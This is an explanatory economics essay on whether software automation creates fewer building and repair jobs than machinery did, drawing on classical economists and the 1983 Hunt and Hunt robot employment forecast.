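# Does software automation create fewer new jobs than mechanical automation did?

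## What counts as mechanical automation, software automation and a new job

Automation is the use of machines or computer programs to do work that people did before. It has ended whole kinds of jobs but has not, so far, left most people out of work. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) gives the standard example of farming, which employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. The people who left the land, or their descendants, moved into factories, services and professions that did not exist before the tractor. Many people expect computers and artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same course. One reason they give is that somebody has to build and repair the new technology.

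The opposing view is that automation by software alone, unlike earlier automation, will create too few new jobs to replace the ones it removes, because a program costs almost nothing to copy and needs few people to keep it running. Both sides use "automation" and "new job" loosely, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement.

### Tasks, jobs and the two kinds of automation

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan or entering an invoice. A job is the set of tasks one person does for pay. The International Labour Office (2007) defines a job in nearly the same way in its classification of occupations, and defines an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar.

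The distinction between jobs and tasks matters because a machine usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job. A clerk whose software enters invoices may still have to chase late payers. In *The Economics of Work and Technology*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2025) says two ideas changed how economists think about technology and work. One is to look at tasks instead of whole jobs, and the other is that the same technology can replace people at some tasks while raising the demand for them at others.

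Mechanical automation is the use of physical equipment to do tasks that people did, with a separate machine needed for each place the work is done. Software automation is the use of programs to do such tasks. The programs run on general-purpose computers and can be copied at almost no cost. A second mill needs its own power loom and people to make, install and mend it, while a payroll program written for one firm can run at ten thousand others without anyone building anything. A rough test is whether automating the same work at one more place takes another machine or only another copy of a program.

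Industrial robots contain a good deal of software. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) defines one as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that its users can program in three or more axes, a wording it takes from the international standard. In that standard, ISO (2021) describes a robot's controller as hardware and software together. Robots still count as mechanical automation because a factory that wants one at a second welding station can copy the welding routine for free but has to buy, install and maintain another robot.

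The cash machine also counts as mechanical automation. Each one sits in a particular wall with a stock of banknotes, and somebody has to install and repair it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists those workers under "computer, automated teller, and office machine repairers". That category also includes people who repair the general-purpose computers on which software runs, which makes it harder to compare the two kinds of automation.

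A banking app is almost purely software automation, because new customers download it onto phones they already own and the bank installs nothing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026) explains that apps and cash machines both reduce the work available to bank tellers. Online banking keeps customers away from branches, so banks need fewer branches, while better cash machines let each remaining branch operate with fewer tellers.

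Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to classify. They fit the definition of software automation because copying one costs almost nothing and the same chips can serve a law firm in the morning and a call centre in the afternoon. But every answer takes computation in a data centre, a building full of specialised chips, and heavier use requires more chips, more power lines and more people to install the equipment and keep it cool. This physical side grows with the total amount of computing, not the number of workplaces, because an office that starts using the model needs no new machine of its own. It therefore makes sense to treat language models as software automation with a mechanical base, and to count the jobs in that base separately.

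### Three meanings of "new job"

In labour statistics an opening is a chance for someone new to enter an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* (2026) defines the number as a sum:

openings = net change in employment + separations

Separations are workers who leave the occupation, either to retire or to do something else. A shrinking occupation can therefore still have many openings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US tellers will fall 13%, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035, but it also expects about 26,800 openings a year. Those figures imply that about 31,300 tellers will leave each year and that banks will replace all but about 4,500 of them.

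"New job" can also mean an occupation that did not exist before. Economists who study this call it new work, and they identify it by looking for job titles or specialties that were absent from an earlier census. A new occupation may employ very few people, and it can grow by drawing workers from other jobs.

The last meaning of "new job" is a net increase in total employment. This is the meaning relevant to whether automation leaves people without work. Because total employment also rises with population, the share of people who have a job is a better measure for comparing decades.

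Even careful writers sometimes count hires as new jobs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Lump-of-Labor Fallacy*, by Mark Paul, gives figures for the United States in 2017 of 64.7 million jobs created and 62.6 million destroyed, a net gain of about 2.2 million. These figures come from a government survey of labour turnover, which counts hires and separations. When a barista quits and the café hires a replacement, both totals rise by one but the number of jobs stays the same, so only the net figure measures growth in employment.

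Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs, 100 of them for clerks who process invoices. Over ten years, local firms adopt software that does 60% of the clerks' work, and the number of clerks falls to 40. The firms also hire ten "automation supervisors", a title nobody held before.

| | Before | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerks | 100 | 40 |
| Automation supervisors | 0 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 900 |
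| Total | 1,000 | 950 |

During those years, 90 clerks retire or change occupation, and the firms fill 30 of their places. Leaving aside turnover among other workers, the town has had 40 openings, 30 for clerks and ten for supervisors. It has gained a new occupation but has 50 fewer jobs. A local newspaper could accurately report the openings and the new occupation and still mislead readers about employment.

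### Where jobs come from after automation

The ten supervisors hold building and servicing jobs, meaning jobs making, installing, running, repairing or updating the automating technology. The table unrealistically assumes that nothing else happens. Jobs can also come from three other sources.

One is more sales of the cheaper product. How much this helps depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Each invoice now takes 0.4 times as much clerical work as before. If the price falls in the same proportion and the elasticity is a constant *e*, the number of clerks after automation is

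100 × 0.4^(1 − *e*)

With *e* at zero, customers buy no more than before and 40 clerks remain, as in the table. With *e* at 0.5, 63 remain. At 1, the extra sales make up for the saved labour and all 100 stay. At 1.5, the firms need 158 clerks, so automation has increased employment in the occupation it automated.

Customers who don't want more invoices processed will spend their savings on something else. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) that higher productivity returns to the economy as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that the resulting spending creates jobs, mostly in occupations that already exist, such as personal trainers. If the town's firms and their customers spend enough to support 50 more hairdressers and builders, employment returns to 1,000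 without any additional clerks or supervisors.

Automation may also come with new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built the framework that most economists now use for this. They call the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks the displacement effect, and the rise in demand when new tasks appear the reinstatement effect. There is also a productivity effect, in which cheaper output leads people to buy more of the product and of other things, raising demand for labour in the tasks that remain. In their model, automation always lowers the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, and it can lower demand for labour even while it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both the labour share and demand for labour.

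Building and servicing jobs are easy to confuse with new tasks in general. In his newsletter Noahpinion in September 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith illustrates the reinstatement effect with the technicians and engineers who made power looms work, and with the web designers who appeared as the internet took over the work of travel agents. The loom technicians had building and servicing jobs, but the web designers are harder to place. One who designs an airline's booking site is building the technology that replaced the travel agent, while one who lays out a restaurant's menu page is doing a different kind of new task.

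The difference between machines and software directly affects only the jobs of building and servicing them. A household that saves $100 on cloth because of machines can spend that money on other things, and so can a household that saves $100 on accounting because of software. This spending can create jobs elsewhere even if the software needs little upkeep. Software could still differ from machinery in how far it lowers prices or in who receives the savings.

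### Technological unemployment and the lump of labour

John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined it as unemployment that arises when the discovery of ways to save labour is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, it can occur even if new uses for labour never run out. Keynes thought it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to a standard of living four to eight times higher within a century. In the long run he expected people to work less, perhaps fifteen hours a week, because they could satisfy their basic needs and would then prefer to spend their energies on other things.

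Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, criticises Keynes for never explaining why people might fail to find new uses for labour, and distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. In the frictional kind, there are enough jobs, but the people out of work lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place, or refuse work that conflicts with how they see themselves. In the structural kind, there are not enough jobs. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, thinks structural technological unemployment is possible, though not inevitable, and expects it would come through a gradual decline in demand for human work. In an earlier handbook chapter, *Technological Unemployment*, Susskind (2021) adds that falling demand for labour can lead to worse pay and worse jobs before it leads to fewer jobs. Steady total employment therefore does not rule out a fall in demand for labour.

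The usual reply to this is that it commits the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. Susskind told the story behind the name in a 2017 TED talk. In 1892 the British economist David Schloss came across a dock worker who had begun to make washers with a machine and felt guilty because he thought he was taking work from other men. Schloss saw that the amount of work was not fixed, because cheaper washers would sell in larger numbers and there would be more of them to make.

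Schloss was right that the amount of work is not fixed, but his conclusion that the other washer-makers would not lose work requires the price elasticity of demand for washers to be above one. If demand barely responds to price, they lose work, and any new jobs appear wherever customers spend the money they saved.

People still often invoke the fallacy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, reports an essay by David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who dismisses fear of AI as the same old error with "updated branding". One of George's examples is that the United States lost about a million bookkeepers after the spreadsheet arrived but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. This is a good illustration of how work can change, but it doesn't establish that the spreadsheet caused the growth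 in analysts, and two occupations can't show what happened to total employment. Lichtenberg also notes that the firm has billions invested in AI, which is a reason to check its examples but not to assume they are false.

Exposing the fallacy refutes only the inference that if software does the work of 60 clerks, total employment must be 60 lower for good. It doesn't guarantee that 60 other jobs will follow or that they will pay as well, and it leaves open who will do the additional work. Susskind accepts that technology increases the amount of work to be done but objects that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor". People gain from the extra work only where they do it better or more cheaply than machines. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes on the other side of the argument, thinks that if AI comes to match human abilities in general, "labor itself becomes optional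 for the economy". Paul concludes for the Roosevelt Institute that there will be work to do as long as needs go unmet, but machines might meet those needs.

Susskind compares two companies to suggest that new products need not employ many people. AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple had 132,000 in 2018. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Apple's headcount excludes the factory workers who assemble its phones and the developers who write apps for them, and jobs of that kind are what is in dispute.

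### The claim in four premises

The claim that software will create too few new jobs does not have to assume a fixed lump of work. It can rest on four premises:

1. Past machines created many building and servicing jobs.
2. Those jobs were a main reason why employment recovered after machines displaced workers.
3. Software creates far fewer building and servicing jobs.
4. No other source of jobs will make up the difference.

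Optimists often rely on the maintenance-jobs argument that automation replaces much of the work it removes with work building, installing and repairing the technology. According to premises 1 and 2, they are right about past automation, but according to premise 3, the argument doesn't carry over to software.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2, which is easy to overlook. If employment recovered in the past mainly because products got cheaper, people spent the money they saved on other things, and new tasks appeared, then a shortage of repair work in software would matter little, and the history of machines would give no particular reason to worry about it. Software might still leave people without work, but only if those other sources of jobs had weakened, which would require a separate argument.

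Such an argument would have to concern premise 4, the only one of the four that is a forecast. Old censuses and current surveys can show how many people mended looms and how many now maintain software, but not how much of the work that appears next will go to people.

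## The argument that machines create jobs for the people who build and repair them

The argument that building and repairing machines creates jobs is about two hundred years old. In the 1820s British manufacturers were replacing hand-loom weavers with power looms, and economists disagreed about what would happen to the weavers. The Swiss economist Jean Charles de Sismondi imagined a machine that made cotton goods 5% cheaper. He thought its owners would dismiss every spinner and weaver in England, while the money customers saved would employ only about one in twenty of them elsewhere.

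The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1830), objected that Sismondi had ignored the work of making the machines. He reasoned that if machinery made goods 5% cheaper, £20,000 spent on it must replace £21,000 spent on wages. He concluded that 20 out of every 21 cotton workers would move into making machinery, the other would make whatever customers bought with the money they saved on cheaper goods, and nobody would be out of work.

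This calculation assumes that the machine wears out within a year. McCulloch knew this, and also worked out what would happen if it lasted ten years and the normal rate of profit was 10%. The owner of a one-year machine has to sell a year's cotton for £22,000 to replace the machine and make £2,000 profit. The owner of a ten-year machine needs only £3,254, which covers the same profit and the £1,254 set aside each year to replace the machine. The price of cotton goods falls to about a seventh, and customers spend what they save on other things, which by McCulloch's reckoning gives work to six-sevenths of the displaced workers. The machine-makers, who took on nearly everyone in the original calculation, now have one machine to build every ten years. McCulloch still concluded that workers would not suffer, but now mostly because customers would spend more on other things.

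### Ricardo's change of mind

According to Karl Marx, McCulloch and other economists, including James Mill, Nassau Senior and John Stuart Mill, held that a machine which displaces workers always frees enough capital to employ the same workers again. Marx later attacked this view as the theory of compensation. David Ricardo admitted that he had supported similar doctrines and gave them up in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821.

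In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers who produce food and other necessities. One year the capitalist has half the men build a machine. Nobody loses work that year, because the builders earn the same wages as before. But the other half produce only £7,500 of necessities, and after the capitalist takes the usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left to pay workers the next year. The capitalist is as rich as before, because the machine is also worth £7,500, but can now employ fewer than half as many people. Building the machine provided one year's work, and afterwards the machine needs only repairs, a cost Ricardo mentions without giving a figure.

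Ricardo didn't think machinery had to harm workers. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he believed that inventions usually came gradually. He also expected cheaper goods to lead to new savings that would in time employ as many people as before. If a country discouraged machinery, he warned, capital would move abroad and its workers would lose even the work that machines provide, since machinery "cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour". This is the closest he came to the argument about building and repairing machines, and he claimed only that machines create some work.

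McCulloch was appalled and wrote to Ricardo that, if he was right, the laws against the Luddites, who had smashed textile machinery, were a disgrace. In print he called Ricardo's example "barely possible". He argued that manufacturers buy machines to supply the market more cheaply, and that if Ricardo's case were common, new machinery would reduce supplies and raise prices, when the opposite had always happened. This is a fair reply to an example in which output falls, but it relies on greater output and lower prices, and gives no new reason to expect much work in the machine shops.

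### Marx's carpet factory

Marx discussed the machine-makers in *Capital Volume One* (1867), using the example of a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 workers at £30 a year each. The manufacturer dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. Raw materials cost £3,000 before and after. The total outlay is still £6,000, but wages have fallen from half of it to a quarter, and no money is left over to employ the 50 elsewhere. Even if the machinery cost only £1,000, Marx calculated, the remaining £500 would employ about 16 of them, and in practice fewer, because they would also need tools and materials.

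Marx argued that making the machinery could not employ all 50 displaced carpet-makers, because making a machine employs fewer people than using it displaces. The £1,500 that used to be carpet-makers' wages now has to cover the mechanics' wages, their employer's profit, and the materials and equipment that go into the machine. He added that the machinery "need not be renewed till it is worn out", so once the carpet factory has its machines, the mechanics need another customer. They can stay in work only if one manufacturer after another replaces workers with machines.

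Some of the money spent on materials also becomes wages for the people who mine the coal and make the iron. But Marx's point about renewal is stronger than his figures suggest. The manufacturer who spends £1,500 on machinery to replace workers who cost £1,500 a year gains only if the machinery lasts more than a year, and the longer it lasts, the less work it provides each year. If it lasts ten years, replacing it costs £150 a year, which would pay at most five people at a carpet-maker's wage. Marx also observed that manufacturers were mechanising machine-making itself, although the 1861 census still counted 60,807 people in the trade in England and Wales.

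People still use the argument, often in a weaker form, as Noah Smith recently did with loom technicians in his Labor Day post on Noahpinion. He doesn't claim that there were as many technicians as weavers, and he bases his case that AI has not reduced employment so far on employment data and surveys of firms. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) summarised the post as suggesting that AI, like earlier technological revolutions, could add at least as many jobs as it destroys. That may turn out to be true, but loom technicians can't be the whole reason, because manufacturers will pay only so much for a loom.

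### Why the new wages are smaller than the old ones

A firm that keeps its output the same will automate only if the machine costs less than the workers. Marx called a version of this an "infallible law". He argued that if output stays the same, producing the machinery, its coal and other supplies must take less labour than the machinery displaces, or the machine-made product would be as expensive as the handmade one.

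Let *W* be the yearly cost of the displaced workers, *P* the price of the machine, *L* its life in years and *M* its yearly upkeep. Leaving interest aside, the firm gains only if

*P* / *L* + *M* < *W*

The builders' wages come out of the machine's price, *P*, and the repairers' wages come out of its maintenance cost, *M*. Together, these wages can't exceed what the firm spends on the machine, so they must be less than *W*, the wages the firm saves by using it. This holds however far back one traces the money. Counting the steelworkers and miners who supplied the machine's builder raises the share of *P* that goes to workers, but that share can't exceed 100%. Interest lowers the limit further, because the firm also has to recover the cost of borrowing.

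A factory might employ ten packers at $40,000 a year each, so that *W* is $400,000. A packing machine costs $1 million, lasts ten years and needs $100,000 of upkeep a year. Its yearly cost is $200,000, half the packers' wages, so the factory buys it. If 60% of both the price and the upkeep goes to wages, and builders and repairers earn $60,000 a year each, then building the machine employs ten people for one year, and maintaining it employs one repairer for as long as it runs.

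Over ten years the packers lose 100 years of work and $4 million in wages. Builders and repairers gain 20 years of work and $1.2 million. Of the remaining $2.8 million, $800,000 goes to the suppliers' profits and other costs, and the factory and its customers keep $2 million.

Defenders of machinery accept Marx's reasoning about machine-makers' jobs too. In FEE's *The Curse of Machinery* (1964), an extract from *Economics in One Lesson*, the free-market journalist Henry Hazlitt wanted to show that machines do not cause unemployment. He imagines a manufacturer who buys a machine that halves the labour needed to make overcoats. Hazlitt counts the machine-makers' jobs as an offset, but admits that they can't match the lost jobs "in terms of payrolls", because then the manufacturer would have saved nothing. He argues that other spending makes up the difference, first by the manufacturer out of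 extra profit and later by customers, once competition lowers the price of coats. Marx would have rejected most of this argument about spending.

### When the limit does not hold

The limit applies to total wages, so a machine can still create more jobs than it removes if the new jobs pay less. Suppose the packing machine is built in a country where the builders earn $5,000 a year. The $600,000 that goes to builders then pays for 120 years of work, more than the 100 years the packers lose, though this does little to help the packers. If builders and repairers earn more than the people the machine replaces, the number of jobs falls by a larger percentage than total wages. In the original example, builders and repairers earn 30% of the wages the packers lose but get only 20% as many years of work.

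Growing output can also create more building and servicing work than the machine removed. Marx imagined a few weavers using power looms to produce 400,000 yards of cloth, where a larger number had produced 100,000 yards by hand. Four times as much cloth takes four times as much raw material, and may take more people to build looms and dig coal than before. In the packing example, each machine provides 20 years of building and repair work per decade, so the factory would need more than five machines, and more than five times its old sales, before builders and repairers outnumbered the packers it had dismissed. Some industries grew by much more than that when they mechanised, and the growth in sales explains the extra jobs for machine-builders and for everyone else who supplied those industries.

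A machine may also do something that workers could not. What a hospital will pay for a magnetic resonance scanner depends on how useful the images are, not on wages saved, because nobody produced such images by hand. Hazlitt makes his concession only for a machine that produces the same kind of coat more cheaply, and leaves aside one that makes better coats. Firms will also pay more than the wages saved for a machine that wastes less material or makes fewer costly mistakes. They can misjudge and pay more for a machine than it saves them, although a firm that keeps doing so will lose money.

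### Building jobs and servicing jobs over time

Even at constant output, the limit applies only over the machine's whole life. Hazlitt pointed out that a new machine may raise employment at first, because the firm pays for it at the start and takes several years to recover the money. In the packing example, ten builders work for a year while the ten packers are still in their jobs. After that, both groups are out of work and one repairer remains.

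The same thing can happen to a whole industry. Suppose 1,000 such factories each install one machine, 200 of them a year for five years, and each machine starts running the year after it is built.

| Year | Machines running | Builders | Repairers | Packers' jobs lost | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | +2,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | +200 |
| 3 | 400 | 2,000 | 400 | 4,000 | −1,600 |
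| 5 | 800 | 2,000 | 800 | 8,000 | −5,200 |
| 6 to 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −7,000 |

By the second year, packing machines have created more jobs than they have destroyed, but by the sixth year the net loss is 9,000. The jobs building machines return in year 11, when the oldest machines need replacing, and disappear again five years later. The 1,000 repairers keep their jobs throughout.

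Servicing jobs thus depend on how many machines there are, while building jobs depend on how fast that number grows and how many machines wear out:

servicing jobs = *s* × *K*

building jobs = *b* × (yearly growth of *K* + machines replaced)

Here *K* is the number of machines, *s* is the number of repairers each machine needs, and *b* is the number of years of work it takes to build one. In the packing example, *s* is 1 and *b* is 10.

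Economists call the link between investment and growth the acceleration principle. Armstrong (1954), in *The Acceleration Principle*, illustrates it with a shoe industry that has 100 machines and replaces ten of them a year. To make 10% more shoes, the industry must buy 20 machines that year instead of ten, so the machine-builders' orders double. If output grows by only half as many shoes the next year, orders fall to 15 or 16, and the machine-builders have less work even though the industry is making more shoes than ever. HET Website's *The Aftalion-Clark Accelerator* gives the general formula, in which investment equals a constant multiplied by the change in demand. It adds that the swings may be gentler in practice, because firms can't be sure that a rise in demand will last and so tend to add capacity gradually.

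### The same limit for software

The inequality applies to software as well as physical machines. Suppose an accounting program costs a firm $100,000 a year in subscription and support, and replaces five clerks who together cost $250,000 a year. The people who write and maintain the program can't earn more than $100,000 a year from that customer, however much upkeep the program needs. A software company can pay more in wages than it collects while investors cover its losses, but not indefinitely.

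Software could still fall much further below the limit than machinery does. Building 1,000 packing machines takes 10,000 years of work, or ten years each. If a program takes 200 years of work to write, that total is the same whether one firm uses it or 1,000 do. With 1,000 customers, it comes to about ten weeks of work for each. This is a good reason to take premise 3 seriously, but programs also need upkeep, and only data can show how much.

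The inequality weakens premise 2 more, the claim that building and servicing jobs were a main reason employment recovered after earlier automation. Where a machine only did the same work more cheaply and output stayed the same, those jobs could not have replaced all the lost wages. They could have replaced a large part, since most of the old wage bill may go to a machine's builders if the machine saves only 5%, but the inequality alone doesn't establish how often that happened. A full recovery in wages also required something else, such as higher sales, customers' spending on other things, or new tasks.

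Cheap upkeep also leaves more money for that other spending. The packing factory and its customers saved $2 million over ten years, and they would have saved $4 million if the machine had cost nothing to build or repair.

How many jobs the money creates depends on who gets it and what they buy. Ricardo thought that a landlord who spent his income on servants would employ far more people than one who spent it on furniture and carriages. Marx pointed out that displaced workers stop buying, so the people who made the goods they bought may lose work too. *Innovation and Employment* (Vivarelli, 2007) reviews the theory and evidence on these effects and concludes that some compensation always takes place, but that nobody can assume it will be complete.

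## How many builders and repairers automated machines have needed

In the early 1980s, American writers were predicting that industrial robots would put millions of people out of work, and also that they would create millions of jobs for technicians. A state committee in Michigan, where car factories were among the heaviest users of robots, asked the W. E. Upjohn Institute, a research organisation, for figures the state could use in planning. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, extended the study to the whole country and estimated how many jobs robots would eliminate and create by 1990.

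The totals are forecasts, but they are based on published data and interviews with robot makers, users and other experts. They are therefore useful evidence on premise 1, the claim that past machines created many building and servicing jobs, even for someone who doubts the predicted number of robots.

### The forecast for 1990

Hunt and Hunt estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and that about 2,000 people worked in making them. Most of the robots welded, painted, or loaded and unloaded other machines. They usually had no sense of sight or touch, and they failed if a part arrived in the wrong position. Hunt and Hunt expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990.

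Robots worked no faster than people, and the interviews suggested that one robot replaced one worker per shift. Running a robot for only one shift a day rarely paid, and most factories didn't run three, so Hunt and Hunt assumed two shifts and two jobs lost per robot. That gave 100,000 to 200,000 jobs lost by 1990, about a quarter of them in the car industry. Against these they set the following new jobs:

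| Work | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making robots | 8,700 | 17,400 |
| Supplying robot makers | 8,091 | 16,182 |
| Engineering robot systems | 5,297 | 10,594 |
| Maintaining robots in the car industry | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Maintaining robots in other industries | 7,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 32,088 | 64,176 |

For the first row, they divided the number of robots they expected American firms to make in 1990 by 1.6, the number they thought one employee would produce in a year. For the suppliers, they used a shortcut based on how much an industry spends on materials. Robot makers spent about 40% of their sales revenue on materials, and the average for American manufacturing was 57%, so each job in making robots would support

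0.40 / (1 − 0.57) = 0.93

jobs at suppliers. The figures for related industries, such as metalworking machinery (0.73) and computers (1.53), suggested that this was about right.

The third row covers the engineers and technicians who fit robots into a production line. Hunt and Hunt estimated what firms would spend on this work, assumed 80% of it would go to pay, and divided that amount by average salaries to get the number of jobs. They called the result highly speculative because hardly anyone was selling complete robot systems yet.

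The maintenance figures are based on one maintenance worker per shift for every ten robots, a rule from an earlier study of the car industry by William Tanner and William Adolfson. With two shifts, that is 0.2 workers per robot. Hunt and Hunt thought this was too few for a factory with only a few robots, but they expected that by 1990 most robots would be in larger groups and would break down less often.

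Each robot would create 0.2 maintenance jobs and eliminate two other jobs, or one repairer for every ten workers replaced. Including builders and engineers raises the total to 0.64 new jobs per robot, or about one for every three lost.

The low estimate is probably too high. It assumes firms would sell 14,175 robots in 1990, exactly half the number in the high estimate. But if the number of robots grew steadily from 7,000 to 50,000, sales in the last year would be only about 11,000, and total new jobs would be closer to 27,000 than 32,000.

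People also expected robots to need operators and programmers. Hunt and Hunt expected few jobs of either kind. A firm that bought a robot to save labour would not want to pay someone to stand beside it, and most robots ran the same program over and over. One manufacturer said a person could learn to program a robot in two hours.

### When robots stop spreading

More than two-thirds of the new jobs in the forecast are in building and installing robots, and the number of these jobs depends on how many robots firms buy each year. Hunt and Hunt's figures imply that each robot needs 0.2 repairers (*s* in the notation used earlier for packing machines) and takes about 1.6 years of work to build (*b*), including work by suppliers and systems engineers.

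In the high estimate, the number of robots grows by almost 40% a year, which would have been unusually fast. The number of digital computers in the United States grew by about 25% a year between 1961 and 1979. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions and are the machines most similar to robots, grew by about 15% a year between 1965 and 1981. After 25 years they made up only 3 or 4% of metal-cutting machine tools, although experts had expected them to spread throughout metalworking.

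Slower growth would have left fewer jobs per robot. The table applies the same values of *s* and *b* to 100 robots, which replace 200 workers in every case.

| Growth in the number of robots | Robots built in the year | Building jobs | Servicing jobs | New jobs per 100 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 40% a year, as in the high estimate | 28 | 44 | 20 | 32 |
| 15% a year, like numerically controlled tools | 13 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
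| None, with each robot lasting 10 years | 10 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| None, with each robot lasting 15 years | 7 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The first two rows leave out replacements, as Hunt and Hunt did, because almost all the robots in use by 1990 would still be new. The lifetimes of 10 and 15 years come from their interviews. Once firms have all the robots they want, the new jobs fall from about a third of those lost to less than a fifth. The true figure could be lower, because Hunt and Hunt assumed productivity in robot-making would rise by only 3.4% a year, which they thought extremely modest for a young industry.

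The jobs building robots also don't have to be near the factories that use them. Hunt and Hunt expected Michigan to have 7,000 to 12,000 robots by 1990, which by their rule would remove about 13,500 to 24,000 jobs there. If local firms made 20% of the country's robots, slightly more than their share in 1981, the state would gain about 5,100 jobs in the low estimate. If they made 40%, it would gain about 17,700 in the high estimate, almost three-quarters of the number lost. Michigan would be building robots that replaced workers in other states. Hunt and Hunt warned that American firms might lose their own customers to Japanese and European robot makers, leaving the United States with little more than the maintenance work.

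### What the forecast leaves out

Hunt and Hunt said that their Upjohn forecast did not predict what would happen to total employment. Mabry and Sharplin (1986), who argued that fears of mass unemployment from automation were old and mistaken, still read it as a net loss of about 100,000 jobs. Subtracting the jobs created from the jobs lost gives a net loss of 68,000 to 136,000.

Hunt and Hunt left out what they called price or competitive effects. If robots made cars cheaper and sales rose, for example, car makers would need more workers. If American firms did without robots, they might lose sales to foreign competitors and employ fewer people anyway. Hunt and Hunt also left out the jobs that the new robot technicians' spending would create in shops and services, and the lost spending of anyone who went without work. They judged both kinds of effect too complex for their study.

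Hunt and Hunt's number of new jobs also looks smaller because it leaves out most of the work of building the conveyors and other special equipment used with robots on a production line. They left this work out because car makers usually installed robots when they were refitting a line for a new model and would have bought similar equipment without the robots.

These choices suit a test of premise 1 because they separate building and servicing jobs from jobs that come from higher sales or other spending. The research firm Metra Martech counted differently and estimated in 2011 that each robot created 3.6 jobs, more than five times Hunt and Hunt's figure. According to Robohub's *Do industrial robots really have a positive impact on employment*, Metra Martech included about 3 million jobs in factories whose products needed a robot's accuracy and consistency. Some of those factories may well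 have depended on robots, but most people who work in an electronics factory do not build or repair robots.

Hunt and Hunt also compared the job losses they expected from robots with the effect of ordinary productivity growth. If American manufacturing output had stayed fixed after 1978 while output per worker rose by 2.1% a year, the slow rate of the late 1970s, the industry would have needed 4.6 million fewer workers by 1990. The losses they expected from robots were 2 to 4% of that number. They pointed out that productivity growth had not caused mass unemployment in the past, because output had normally grown too. In such an economy, 64,000 jobs for robot builders and repairers could have made little difference.

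### Ten technicians for every robot

In 1982 the forecasters Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted that the United States would have as many as 1.5 million robotics technicians by 1990, mostly to maintain robots. *Newsweek* published an estimate that another 800,000 people would work in robot manufacturing. Together, the two estimates come to more than 2 million jobs, at least 35 times Hunt and Hunt's high estimate.

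Hunt and Hunt compared these numbers with forecasts of how many robots there would be. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by 1990, so each robot would have had ten technicians. The country would have had more robotics technicians than it then had engineering and science technicians of every kind, and more people making robots than making motor vehicles.

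The prediction of 1.5 million technicians also implies much larger job losses, so it is a poor reason for optimism. At 0.2 maintenance workers per robot, that many technicians would maintain 7.5 million robots. By the rule of two jobs lost per robot, those robots would have replaced 15 million workers. For comparison, American manufacturing employed about 20.5 million people in 1978. Any forecast of a very large number of repair jobs has the same implication, unless each machine needs far more maintenance than robots did.

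Some pessimistic forecasts were no more careful than the optimistic ones. A study by Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid- to late 1980s, as the economy adopted robots and production moved abroad. Choate did not estimate how many of those losses robots would cause. The Secretary of Labor, meanwhile, said that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists.

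### Technicians and mechanics today

American statistics have no separate category for people who repair industrial robots. The nearest is electro-mechanical and mechatronics technologists and technicians, who install, test and repair computer-controlled machinery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electro-mechanical and Mechatronics Technologists and Technicians* puts their number at 15,000 in 2024 and projects about 200 more, or 1%, by 2034. Wagedex's *Electro-Mechanical and Mechatronics Technologists and Technicians Salary*, which republishes the bureau's figures, lists 15,520 such jobs in May 2025. This occupation best fits the prediction Cetron and O'Toole made more than forty years ago, and it has about 1% of the workers they expected.

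Even so, 15,000 understates the work that robots provide, because many people who look after robots have other job titles. In the car factories that Hunt and Hunt studied, most of these workers were electricians, and firms with few robots needed technicians who could also maintain other equipment. The people who design and make robots also belong to other occupations. On the other hand, some of the 15,000 don't work on factory robots, because the category includes people who test electronic instruments or maintain unmanned submarines.

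Industrial machinery mechanics are far more numerous, with 439,600 in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* projects growth of 16%, or 70,700 jobs, by 2034. The bureau expects automated machinery to create much of this work, especially automated conveyors, whose belts, motors and rollers need regular care. These mechanics also repair robotic welding arms.

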